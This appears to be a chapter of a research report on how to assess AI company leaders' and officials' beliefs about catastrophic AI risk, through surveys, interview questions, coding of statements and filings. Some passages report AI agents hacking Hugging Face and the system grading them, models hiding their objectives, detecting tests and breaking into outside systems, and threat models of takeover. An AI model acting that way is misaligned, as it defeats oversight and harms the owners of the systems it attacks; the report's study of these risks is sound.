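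### Surveys of officials and legislators

The best survey of officials comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and received 111 completed questionnaires. Sixteen people answered in interviews. About 87% of participants worked or had worked for the US government, including former under secretaries, retired generals and senior staff of the National Security Council. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Bridget Williams, a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the launch that her institute had found such people very difficult to reach.

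The median official surveyed saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. One in four gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk would be acceptable. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their limit. That 61% includes people who thought the risk was equal to their limit, and many participants declined to name one.

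At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described participants as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Her own figures don't support this, since half of the participants put the chance at one in three or less.

The survey probably overstates the concern of American officials as a whole. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours people who already consider AI an important issue, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. But they stopped collecting answers on 15 July, days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so some participants might give higher numbers now.

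Surveys of legislators have mostly asked about regulation and the everyday use of AI. In March 2026, 40 members of the 132-seat Ohio General Assembly answered a six-question anonymous poll on AI. Most used it in their work but were unsure how to regulate it or who should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Opinions this unsettled may depend on who last spoke to the legislator. Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested different ways of presenting AI to American state legislators and found that stories about its effects on society were as persuasive as expert information. Opening a questionnaire with a vivid account of an AI disaster could therefore cause the concern that legislators go on to report.

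### The missing survey of executives

These are the main estimates side by side:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
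| US national security practitioners, mid-2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI operates outside human control within ten years | 33% |

Nobody appears to have published a systematic survey of frontier company executives or heads of government on catastrophic risk. Schuett and colleagues surveyed many people from AI companies but did not report executives' answers separately. Consultancies regularly survey business leaders about AI, but mostly those whose companies buy it.

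The surveys in the table are still useful for comparison. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at 20% is well above the typical AI researcher of 2023 and close to the typical safety specialist. But an assessor can't infer executives' beliefs from these surveys, because a leader's beliefs may differ from those of the staff. The assessor has to rely instead on executives' interviews, public statements and actions.

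### Asking without exposing anyone

Some questions are risky to answer honestly. An assessor might want to know how many of a company's researchers would refuse to work on a training run they thought was dangerous, since staff can informally veto a project. But a researcher who says she would refuse might lose her job if her answer leaked.

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people by adding chance to their answers. In one version, each researcher rolls a die in private. If she rolls a 1 she says yes, and if she rolls a 6 she says no, whatever she thinks. On any other number, which comes up with probability 2/3, she tells the truth. Since a yes may mean only that she rolled a 1, she can always deny that she meant it.

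The assessor can't tell which answers are genuine but knows how many to expect from the die. If *p* is the true share of researchers who would refuse, the share who say yes should be (2/3)*p* + 1/6. Suppose 40% of 300 researchers say yes. Then

*p* = (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 0.35, or 35%.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 300) ÷ (2/3), which is about 8 percentage points. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a margin of about 5 points. With 300 people, the extra privacy is usually worth this loss of precision.

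The method works very badly with 20 people. The margin of error grows to about 32 points, so an estimate of 35% would be consistent with anything from 3% to 67%. Even if those 20 are the entire group, such as every chief executive in the industry, the margin is still nearly 25 points, because the dice add random error even when there is no sampling error.

The method doesn't reveal any individual's view either, although answers disclose more than participants may realise. Of those who would refuse, 5/6 say yes, compared with 1/6 of the others. If 35% of the group would refuse, someone who says yes has about a 73% chance of being one of them. That is far from proof, but a cautious executive who worked it out might decline to take part.

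A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question in a count. The assessor randomly divides participants into two groups and shows one group four harmless statements, such as "I have used AI to plan a holiday". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.45, the difference of 0.35 suggests that 35% of participants agree with the sensitive statement.

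In a list experiment, someone who reports agreeing with three of the five statements doesn't reveal which three, so her view on the sensitive statement stays hidden. Agreeing with all five would reveal it, so designers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept. List experiments are also less precise than randomised response. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points with 300 people and about 88 with 20, which makes a result from 20 people worthless.

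Both methods suit the staff of a large company, or perhaps the 535 members of the US Congress. They can't show what a single person such as Mark Zuckerberg thinks, so an assessor who wants to know that has to ask him openly.

### Six questions for a leader

The questions below are for interviewing a company leader. For an official, question 5 would be about supporting a rule that delays companies in the official's own country.

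1. "What is the probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people by the end of 2050? Separately, what is the probability that humans will have permanently lost control of AI by then?"

The question asks for numbers because "a serious risk" can mean 1% to one person and 50% to another. It separates death from loss of control because the safety leaders surveyed in February disagreed about what a combined question meant. It offers no example odds because examples could push the answer down.

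2. "What are those two probabilities for the end of 2030?"

A leader who expects no danger before 2040 can race now and plan to slow down later without contradiction. The fixed date matches the form of question 1, and a higher answer to this question than to question 1 would show that the leader had misunderstood. A fixed date is also simpler than a range. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for early, middle and late forecasts, 17 of their 111 participants gave years that were out of order.

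3. "What is the most likely way for either of these to happen?"

The cause a leader fears affects which limits she would find useful. Someone who fears terrorists may want to restrict who can use a model, whereas someone who fears loss of control has a reason to slow training itself. The leader answers in her own words because a list of causes would suggest some she had never considered.

4. "If any change in speed affected every developer in the world equally, would you want AI capabilities to advance faster than now, at the same speed, more slowly, or not at all?"

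This question leaves out competition, so respondents who prefer speed can't use China to justify it. It adapts a question that Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023, when about 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

5. "Would you delay your next frontier training run by six months if no other developer did? What if every American developer verifiably did the same? What if every American and Chinese developer did?"

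The question specifies six months because that is an obvious sacrifice, whereas almost anyone can support "responsible development". Its three parts distinguish a leader who would act alone from one who needs rivals to join, and the word "verifiably" is there so that fear of cheating doesn't affect the answer. China has its own part because its participation may be decisive. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, which proposes a conditional walkout by researchers, leaves open whether Western researchers would join a walkout that left out the Chinese companies.

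6. "For each of the following rival leaders, how likely is it that he or she would say yes to the last part of question 5?"

This measures the distrust that can keep leaders racing in an assurance game. If several leaders say yes to question 5 but give their rivals a 10% chance of doing the same, they are mistaken about one another, and an assessor with permission to share the answers could correct the mistake. Better information won't help if the leaders are right about their rivals.

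The interviewer should ask the questions in the same order every time. Talking about mass death first might make a leader more willing to accept limits, and there are too few participants to measure that effect by varying the order. She should accept "I don't know" as an answer and note whether the leader answered alone or with a press officer in the room. She should first test the questions on former executives and officials, because a sitting head of a frontier company is unlikely to agree to a second interview if the first goes badly.

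## How to code public statements for beliefs about danger

Few leaders will sit for an interview like the one above, but most of them often talk about AI in public. Researchers turn these statements into data by coding them, which means sorting them into categories under written rules. The rules allow a second person to check the work and prevent an assessor from inferring a belief from only the most frightening quotations.

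### The procedure

The assessor first fixes a list of speakers and a period, such as January to November 2026, then gathers everything each speaker said publicly about AI in that period, including comments about products and profits. A chief executive who mentions catastrophe in five of ten interviews sounds worried, but less so if he also gave 40 interviews about business without mentioning it. One continuous passage to one audience counts as one statement, and reposts don't count again.

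For each statement, the assessor records the date, venue and audience, whether the speaker raised the danger or was asked about it, and whether the words were prepared. Six more fields describe its content. The table shows them filled in for a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where Amodei fears that "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet", and for the plan that follows it.

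| Field | What to record | Amodei's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0: no serious harm; 1: serious harm short of catastrophe; 2: mass death; 3: extinction or permanent loss of control | 1, with worse to come: hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Probability | A number, or the speaker's exact words | No number; "could" and "my worry" |
| Time horizon | A date or range, and what the speaker expects by then | 6 to 12 months until a swarm has the ability |
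| Cause | Misuse, loss of control or something else | Loss of control of misaligned agents |
| Proposed response | The measure, and who should take it | Pacing, by companies and then governments |
| Commitment | None, conditional or unconditional | Unconditional, but only for embedded evaluators |

The severity and time horizon entries are easy to get wrong. Amodei uses the word "catastrophic" shortly before this statement, so a coder who follows his adjectives would enter a 2 for severity. The severity code should reflect the harm he describes. The time horizon is for the swarm's ability to take over the internet, not for an attack, so "Amodei expects AI to seize the internet within a year" would be a bad summary.

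If a speaker gives no probability, coders should record it as missing rather than infer a number from the wording, because people attach different numbers to the same phrase. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent found that colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

The same fields work for people who reject the danger. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). He thinks the biggest near-term risk is AI's influence on how people think and vote. The coder should score this as a 1 for severity with a clear cause, and separately mark his explicit denial of anything worse, since a leader who has never mentioned extinction has not denied it.

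### Checking agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two coders should work separately, preferably without seeing the speaker's name. Suppose they judge whether each of 100 statements describes a catastrophe:

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 57 | 13 |
| First coder says no | 3 | 27 |

They agree on 84 statements, so observed agreement is 0.84. Some of that is luck. The first coder says yes 70% of the time and the second 60%, so if both had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said yes with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and both no with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved:

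kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one common scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a similar measure, wanted at least 0.80 but would accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so 0.65 falls just short of his lower threshold. The 0.65 is also uncertain, because with only 100 statements the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.81.

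The first coder said yes to 13 statements that the second rejected, while the second said yes to only three that the first rejected, so the first coder probably has a looser definition of catastrophe. He may be treating alarming adjectives as evidence that the speaker expects one. The two should discuss these 16 statements, rewrite the rule and test it on new statements.

Kappa can be low for rare codes, such as unconditional commitments, even when coders usually agree. Suppose two coders read 100 statements. Both say no to 90, both say yes to 2, and each alone says yes to 4 others. They agree 92% of the time, but kappa is only 0.29, because two people who nearly always say no would agree on most statements by chance. It is best to report both figures. For severity, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3.

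None of this tests sincerity. Two coders can agree perfectly about what a liar said.

### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of statements by hand takes months, so researchers increasingly give the coding rules to a language model. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than paid online workers at labelling tweets and news articles. The same year, Nicholas Pangakis and two colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science. Its median accuracy was 85%, but it did badly on several tasks, and it wasn't obvious in advance which ones.

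Errors of this size can change a study's conclusions. In 2025 Joachim Baumann and colleagues found that researchers who relied on labels from the best models they tested would reach the wrong conclusion about roughly one hypothesis in three. Current models are much better, so these error rates are probably out of date. But however good the model, a researcher can still try different prompts until the results suit her. To prevent this, she should fix the prompt in advance, have people code a random sample of a few hundred statements, and report the kappa between their codes and the model's.

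AI models may also be biased when used to code statements by AI leaders. Claude, for example, is made by the company Amodei runs, which competes with Altman's. Removing names and using models from at least two companies would be sensible, although a model may still recognise a famous essay.

### Two methods from the study of political leaders

Political scientists have faced the same problem for decades, because they can't interview most heads of state either. Nathan Leites developed operational code analysis in the early 1950s to study the Soviet Politburo. An operational code is a leader's set of beliefs about how politics works and how to act in it. In 1998 Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published a way to measure it by counting verbs.

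The coder marks each verb that describes a political actor's action as cooperative (supporting, promising, rewarding) or hostile (opposing, threatening, punishing). An index called P-1 measures how friendly the leader thinks other actors are. It is the cooperative share of the verbs about those actors minus the hostile share, so it runs from −1 to +1. If a speech has 40 such verbs, 10 cooperative and 30 hostile, P-1 is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50.

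A P-1 score that counts only verbs about China, or only verbs about rival companies, is a rough measure of distrust, so it helps in assessing whether a leader would cooperate but gives little evidence of whether she fears AI. The coder should leave out sentences in which AI does the harm. Otherwise "AI could kill us all" might count as hostility from a political actor and make the speaker look suspicious of foreigners.

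Software now does most of the counting, so the same speech always gets the same score, but it is harder to establish whether the score reflects a belief. Schafer and Walker found that Tony Blair and Bill Clinton both portrayed democracies as friendlier than other states, as one would expect. Jonathan Renshon compared John F. Kennedy's public speeches with private material and found them broadly consistent. But Schafer and Scott Crichlow found that Clinton's prepared speeches and spontaneous remarks gave different results, so an assessor shouldn't compare one leader's speeches with another's interviews. These tests involved presidents and prime ministers, who talk about other states constantly. There seems to be no similar validation for the heads of AI companies.

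Robert Axelrod's cognitive maps, from his 1976 book *Structure of Decision*, record why a leader expects something to happen. The coder draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and marks it plus if the cause increases the effect or minus if it reduces it. The coder then multiplies the signs along a path to find the overall effect. In Amodei's essay, pacing reduces the growth of capabilities (minus), faster growth makes it harder for safety work to keep up (minus), and safety work that keeps up reduces the damage (minus). The product of the three minuses is a minus, so on Amodei's map pacing reduces the damage.

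Another path on the same map has the opposite sign. Amodei thinks that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers, so restraint increases their share of AI (plus), which increases a different danger (plus). The map doesn't show which path is stronger, but it suggests that good evidence that China would slow down too might change his mind, because it would weaken the second path without affecting the first.

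Axelrod tried the method on verbatim records of a British government committee that discussed policy on Persia in 1918. Its members' arguments contained almost no feedback loops, in which an effect eventually acts on its own cause, though real politics is full of them. The members may have thought that simply, or they may have simplified their arguments to persuade each other. The doubt is greater for an essay, because its author always wants to persuade. Researchers have also validated these maps less thoroughly than they have the operational code, partly because the maps take so much work to draw. The maps are better for finding questions to ask a leader than for predicting what the leader will do.

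### What a false statement costs in each venue

Most public statements about AI risk have the same consequences for the speaker whether or not they are sincere. But the penalties for falsehood are much heavier in some venues than in others, and they apply to different things.

A leader can exaggerate or hide a fear of AI on social media with little consequence beyond embarrassment, unless the post moves a share price. Elon Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million in 2018 to settle with the US securities regulator over his posts about taking the company private. The penalty is about the same in interviews, but the interviewer can ask a follow-up question, and the leader has less time to prepare the answer. An essay explains the leader's reasoning more fully, and critics will quote it back for years, but staff and lawyers may have changed every line.

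Sworn testimony is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Federal perjury law sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for any important statement that the witness does not believe, including claims about their own beliefs. But prosecutors would have to prove what the witness believed, and careful wording makes that almost impossible. The Future of Life Institute records that Musk, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, warned jurors that AI "could kill us all". Anyone who puts the chance above zero can truthfully swear to that. Stressing the danger also helped his case that OpenAI had abandoned its mission to develop AI safely for everyone.

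Securities filings carry the most reliable penalty for misstatements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over an important misstatement or omission in the document it files to sell shares, without proving that it meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that even a statement of opinion can count as a misstatement if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion. But the law mostly punishes companies for leaving risks out and rarely for listing too many, and a clear warning can help them in court if the shares later fall. A filing is therefore good evidence of what a company knows, but much weaker evidence of how worried its leaders are.

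### Anthropic's prospectus as a test

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, only a month after Amodei's essay, so an assessor can compare what the company and its chief executive told two audiences.

The length of the risk warnings in a company's IPO filing probably reflects its lawyers' caution more than its executives' fear. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. For Axios, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. But second place in the Axios comparison went to the quantum computer maker Quantinuum, with 50,400 words, and few people think quantum computers will end humanity.

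The wording is more informative. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reprints the main sentence, which says "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This scores 3 for severity on the scheme above, higher than Amodei's passage about the internet. The causes include misuse, weapons and a high degree of autonomy. The sentence contains no probability, time horizon or commitment.

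It also attributes the concerns to unnamed people, so the sentence would be true even if none of Anthropic's directors shared them, as long as somebody at the company did. Mowshowitz complains about the passive voice and thinks Anthropic is playing down the danger quite a lot. Nolan (2026) gives some support for this in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noting that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The Future of Life Institute gives his figure as roughly 25%, but for "catastrophic outcomes", a broader category. A coder should find Amodei's own words before entering either version.

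The form of the document explains some of the difference. Before the filing, the website The State of AI argued that risk factors exist to warn investors about losing money, and predicted that Anthropic would translate catastrophe into more familiar risks. Anthropic largely did so. For example, it wrote that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, then listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Because a prospectus is meant to warn investors about financial risks, an assessor shouldn't conclude from such passages that the directors care only about money.

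The public and investors also heard different things about how to respond to the danger. In the essay, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. A draft of the prospectus from the same month described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The two statements are compatible on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic will pace itself only if the industry does, but their emphasis differs. Anthropic did warn both audiences about autonomous systems acting against human intentions. A view is more likely to be sincere when a leader repeats it to audiences that want to hear different things.

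The best evidence in the prospectus is its specific admissions. Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline". It also wrote in the draft that models may know when they are being tested, which limits how well it can assess their safety. Four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Investors could sue if these statements were false. Most of a company's directors must also sign such a filing, so Anthropic's directors can't plausibly claim later that nobody told them about these problems.

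It is less clear that publishing the warnings hurt Anthropic. Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point, because the company courts customers who want a careful supplier. The prospectus therefore shows that the directors knew about the danger, but not how likely any of them thinks a catastrophe is.

### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

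The closest thing to a published coding scheme is one of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades nine AI companies. For this indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", the institute judges whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe and discuss the risk in an evidence-based way. It considers how often they do so and how specific and prominent their statements are. Blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements count, but technical papers and formal safety frameworks do not.

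The institute's staff compile quotations for this indicator, but nobody scores it separately. Outside experts give each company a letter grade for a whole domain, in this case ten indicators about sharing information. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a kappa to measure how well the experts agree. Each expert also decides how to weight the indicators. If all ten counted equally, going from an F to an A on extreme risk would raise a company's domain score by 0.4 points out of about 4 and its overall score by 0.07. Because the weights vary, outsiders can't tell how much Musk's warnings helped xAI, which got a D in this domain.

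The Future of Life Institute also applies its rules loosely. The rules exclude safety frameworks, but the evidence for Meta includes a new version of the company's framework. The same entry quotes a paper that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote before he joined. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, the institute listed two revisions of a safety framework as the only new evidence for Google DeepMind. Both editions include predictions about job losses. These may fit the institute's definition of catastrophe, which includes "societal-scale disruption", but they are weak evidence of whether a leader fears mass death or loss of control. Musk's quotations go back to 2014, while Alibaba's entry is one sentence with no quotations.

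A more serious problem is that the institute infers leaders' attitudes from what they say. It says that their willingness to discuss extreme risks openly "indicates a precautionary approach". But a leader may warn about AI to attract safety-minded researchers, to encourage regulation that hurts smaller rivals, or because he is frightened and intends to race anyway. Elsewhere in the report, the institute concludes that leaders' reassuring messages don't match their companies' conduct, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Their warnings are probably no more reliable.

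People who reject the danger and people who stay silent about it can also get the same low score on this indicator. Mensch speaks often and plainly about extreme risk and rejects it, while Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. Both are likely to score badly, but only Mensch has revealed anything about his beliefs. According to a Reuters report that the institute cites, Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so Liang might be very worried about AI or not worried at all.

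The indicator is easier to defend as a measure of openness, because AI companies know things about their systems that nobody else does, and the public benefits when they share them. (Another indicator in the same domain, which rewards companies for endorsing the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence, is harder to justify.) The quotations come with links, so an assessor can use them as a starting list, check each against the original for its date and audience, and add the many less striking statements that the institute had no reason to collect.

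## What company leaders have said about the danger

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia did not join them. Several of these people have since changed what they say, some more than once, so a quotation is of little use without its date.

### The 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the 2023 statement. The signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, also signed.

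Scott's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not sign, and neither did Zuckerberg, Pichai, Musk or Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. Musk had warned about extinction for years, so a missing signature is poor evidence that someone rejects the danger. Nor does a signature show that someone thinks extinction is likely, since a person who put the chance at 1% could honestly sign.

### Sam Altman

Altman gave some of his gravest warnings before he had an AI company. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to appear but less likely to kill everyone. This passage and most of the older quotations below come from the journalist Garrison Lovely's compilation of executives' remarks up to December 2024.

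In January 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That May, when senators asked him a similar question under oath, he did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. In November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2024 he published an essay saying that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might arrive within "a few thousand days", and the only risk he named was to jobs.

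He may have believed throughout that the danger lies in future systems, not present ones. In 2023 he told a group of developers that existing models weren't dangerous, and in December 2024 he said many safety concerns would arise only with superintelligence. But that belief doesn't explain why he left the danger out of an essay about superintelligence.

Sam Altman has since raised the danger again. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a September post in which he wrote that humans could lose control of AI, or that one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. On a podcast covered in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* that November, he said people might cede control of the future to AI "intentionally or accidentally". In these remarks, he did not say how likely either danger was or when it might occur.

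### Dario Amodei

In October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. His estimate combined the risks of faulty models, misuse by people or states, conflict between them, and society's failure to cope. Nolan gives the same range for AI destroying humanity, which overstates what Amodei said. In November 2024, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. He avoided giving a figure and said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to its article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

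Amodei returned to the subject at length in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. He was more definite by June, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) called such AI likely if existing trends continue for another year or two.

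Of the ways people might misuse AI, he worried most about biological attacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", although he didn't expect one to happen as soon as it became possible. He rejected the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, but still thought a capable, independent and poorly controlled system was "a recipe for existential danger".

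Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei discusses the danger under the mild heading of "autonomy risks" instead of writing bluntly that everyone might die. The complaint is fair, and coders who search for alarming words could miss the passage. Amodei also wrote that he did not intend to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", so coders can't take a probability from his essay.

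In the same essay he wrote that "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" would justify much more significant action. By September he thought the danger called for slowing down. Part of his evidence was the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei stressed that the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

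He warned that a stronger swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends between March and September 2027. He would be wrong if more capable models also turned out to be better behaved, or if defences improved as fast as attacks. Tests of hacking ability might refute his forecast, but a year without a takeover wouldn't, because the forecast is about what agents will be able to do.

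Amodei's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recalls that in early 2025 Amodei expected AI to write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This largely came true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code.

### Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai

Hassabis has changed his message less than Altman or Amodei. He worries that people will misuse AI and that autonomous systems will do things nobody intended. When interviewers ask for his p(doom), he says it is above zero but declines to give a figure. He has generally expected AI to match human abilities around 2030. In July 2026 he called for urgent action during the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

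Pichai can overrule Hassabis, so his views matter at least as much. In April 2023 he told CBS that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. A voice-over then said he meant control over disinformation and fake images. It is unclear from the broadcast whether that was Pichai's meaning or the reporter's, so anyone classifying his statement would need the full recording. In a podcast interview in June 2025, Pichai called the underlying risk of catastrophe fairly high but expected humanity to unite to prevent it.

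### Elon Musk

Musk has warned about AI in public for longer than most of his rivals. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and he has since put the risk of extinction as high as 20%, according to Axios. In the early years he feared that AI would improve so quickly that it would become dangerous before anyone noticed. More recently he has argued that the danger comes from training AI to say things that aren't true. He also uses this argument to promote xAI's model, Grok, as truth-seeking.

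At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said AI would probably be good for humanity, and that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it happen. His remark suggests that a leader can believe in the danger without being very determined to avoid it.

### Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman

In 2016 an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he replied "more hysterical". He argued that people had built planes before they worked on flight safety, and that nobody would have built one if safety had come first. In April 2024 he said that nothing the field would work on in the next year was "really in the ballpark" of existential risks. In July 2025, after that year had passed, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it published, but he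 did not mention extinction.

In February 2023, Nadella told CBS that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that people should begin by using powerful models only where humans are unquestionably in charge. In June he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about AI reaching human level, or reaching it fast, because it would bring abundance to eight billion people. These statements are compatible if he thinks runaway AI is serious but easy to prevent. A coder should therefore give him a high but conditional score for severity and leave the probability blank.

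Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, worries much more openly. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he argued that containing AI and synthetic biology would be extremely hard but necessary. In late 2025, while announcing a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", he said Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might escape human control. He and Scott both signed the extinction statement, while Nadella, who outranks them, has voiced less concern.

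### Jensen Huang

Huang's view has been the most consistent. In a November 2023 profile, he compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. In September 2026, he called predictions of extinction irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

News outlets have reported Jensen Huang's estimate of the risk in two ways. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports a "0% chance" of AI doomsday, while Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reports a 0% chance that AI will end the world by 2030. Someone who feared a catastrophe in 2040 could agree with Revell's version. An assessor should record the 2030 deadline unless Huang has explicitly ruled out later dates too.

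In 2023 Huang also told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. An interviewer could usefully ask him how he would apply that rule to companies whose models now do much of the work of building the next one.

### Chinese developers

Good sources on the leaders of Chinese companies are scarce. Eddie Wu of Alibaba said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point, and that the goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. He spoke mostly about the benefits, while Amodei describes almost the same process as a danger.

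DeepSeek sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to a government-organised conference in November 2025. He said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, and that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years. That is a 1 for severity on the scale used earlier, because he was describing mass unemployment and not mass death. His speech doesn't show what Liang Wenfeng thinks.

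### Lovely's comparison

Lovely collected these remarks because he thought journalists had paid too little attention to the heads of the largest technology firms. He found that the leaders of specialised AI companies had warned of extinction, while most heads of the larger firms dismissed or played down the idea. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, said in 2018 that fear of an AI overlord was "overhyped".

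The contrast remains, but it is less sharp than it was in 2024. Pichai now concedes a substantial risk, and Musk's AI company is part of SpaceX, which is not a small specialist. Lovely also observed that Altman and Amodei were talking less about extinction as their companies grew, but both have since talked about it more. Huang predicted in 2023 that AI would be able to reason in two or three years, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model within one.

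### Private words and court records

Leaders might exaggerate in public, so reports of what they say in private are valuable. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in May 2026, made many old emails public. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted this and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

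The verdict therefore does not show whether OpenAI's founders believed in the danger. The judge had also made clear that she did not want the trial to become a debate over AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

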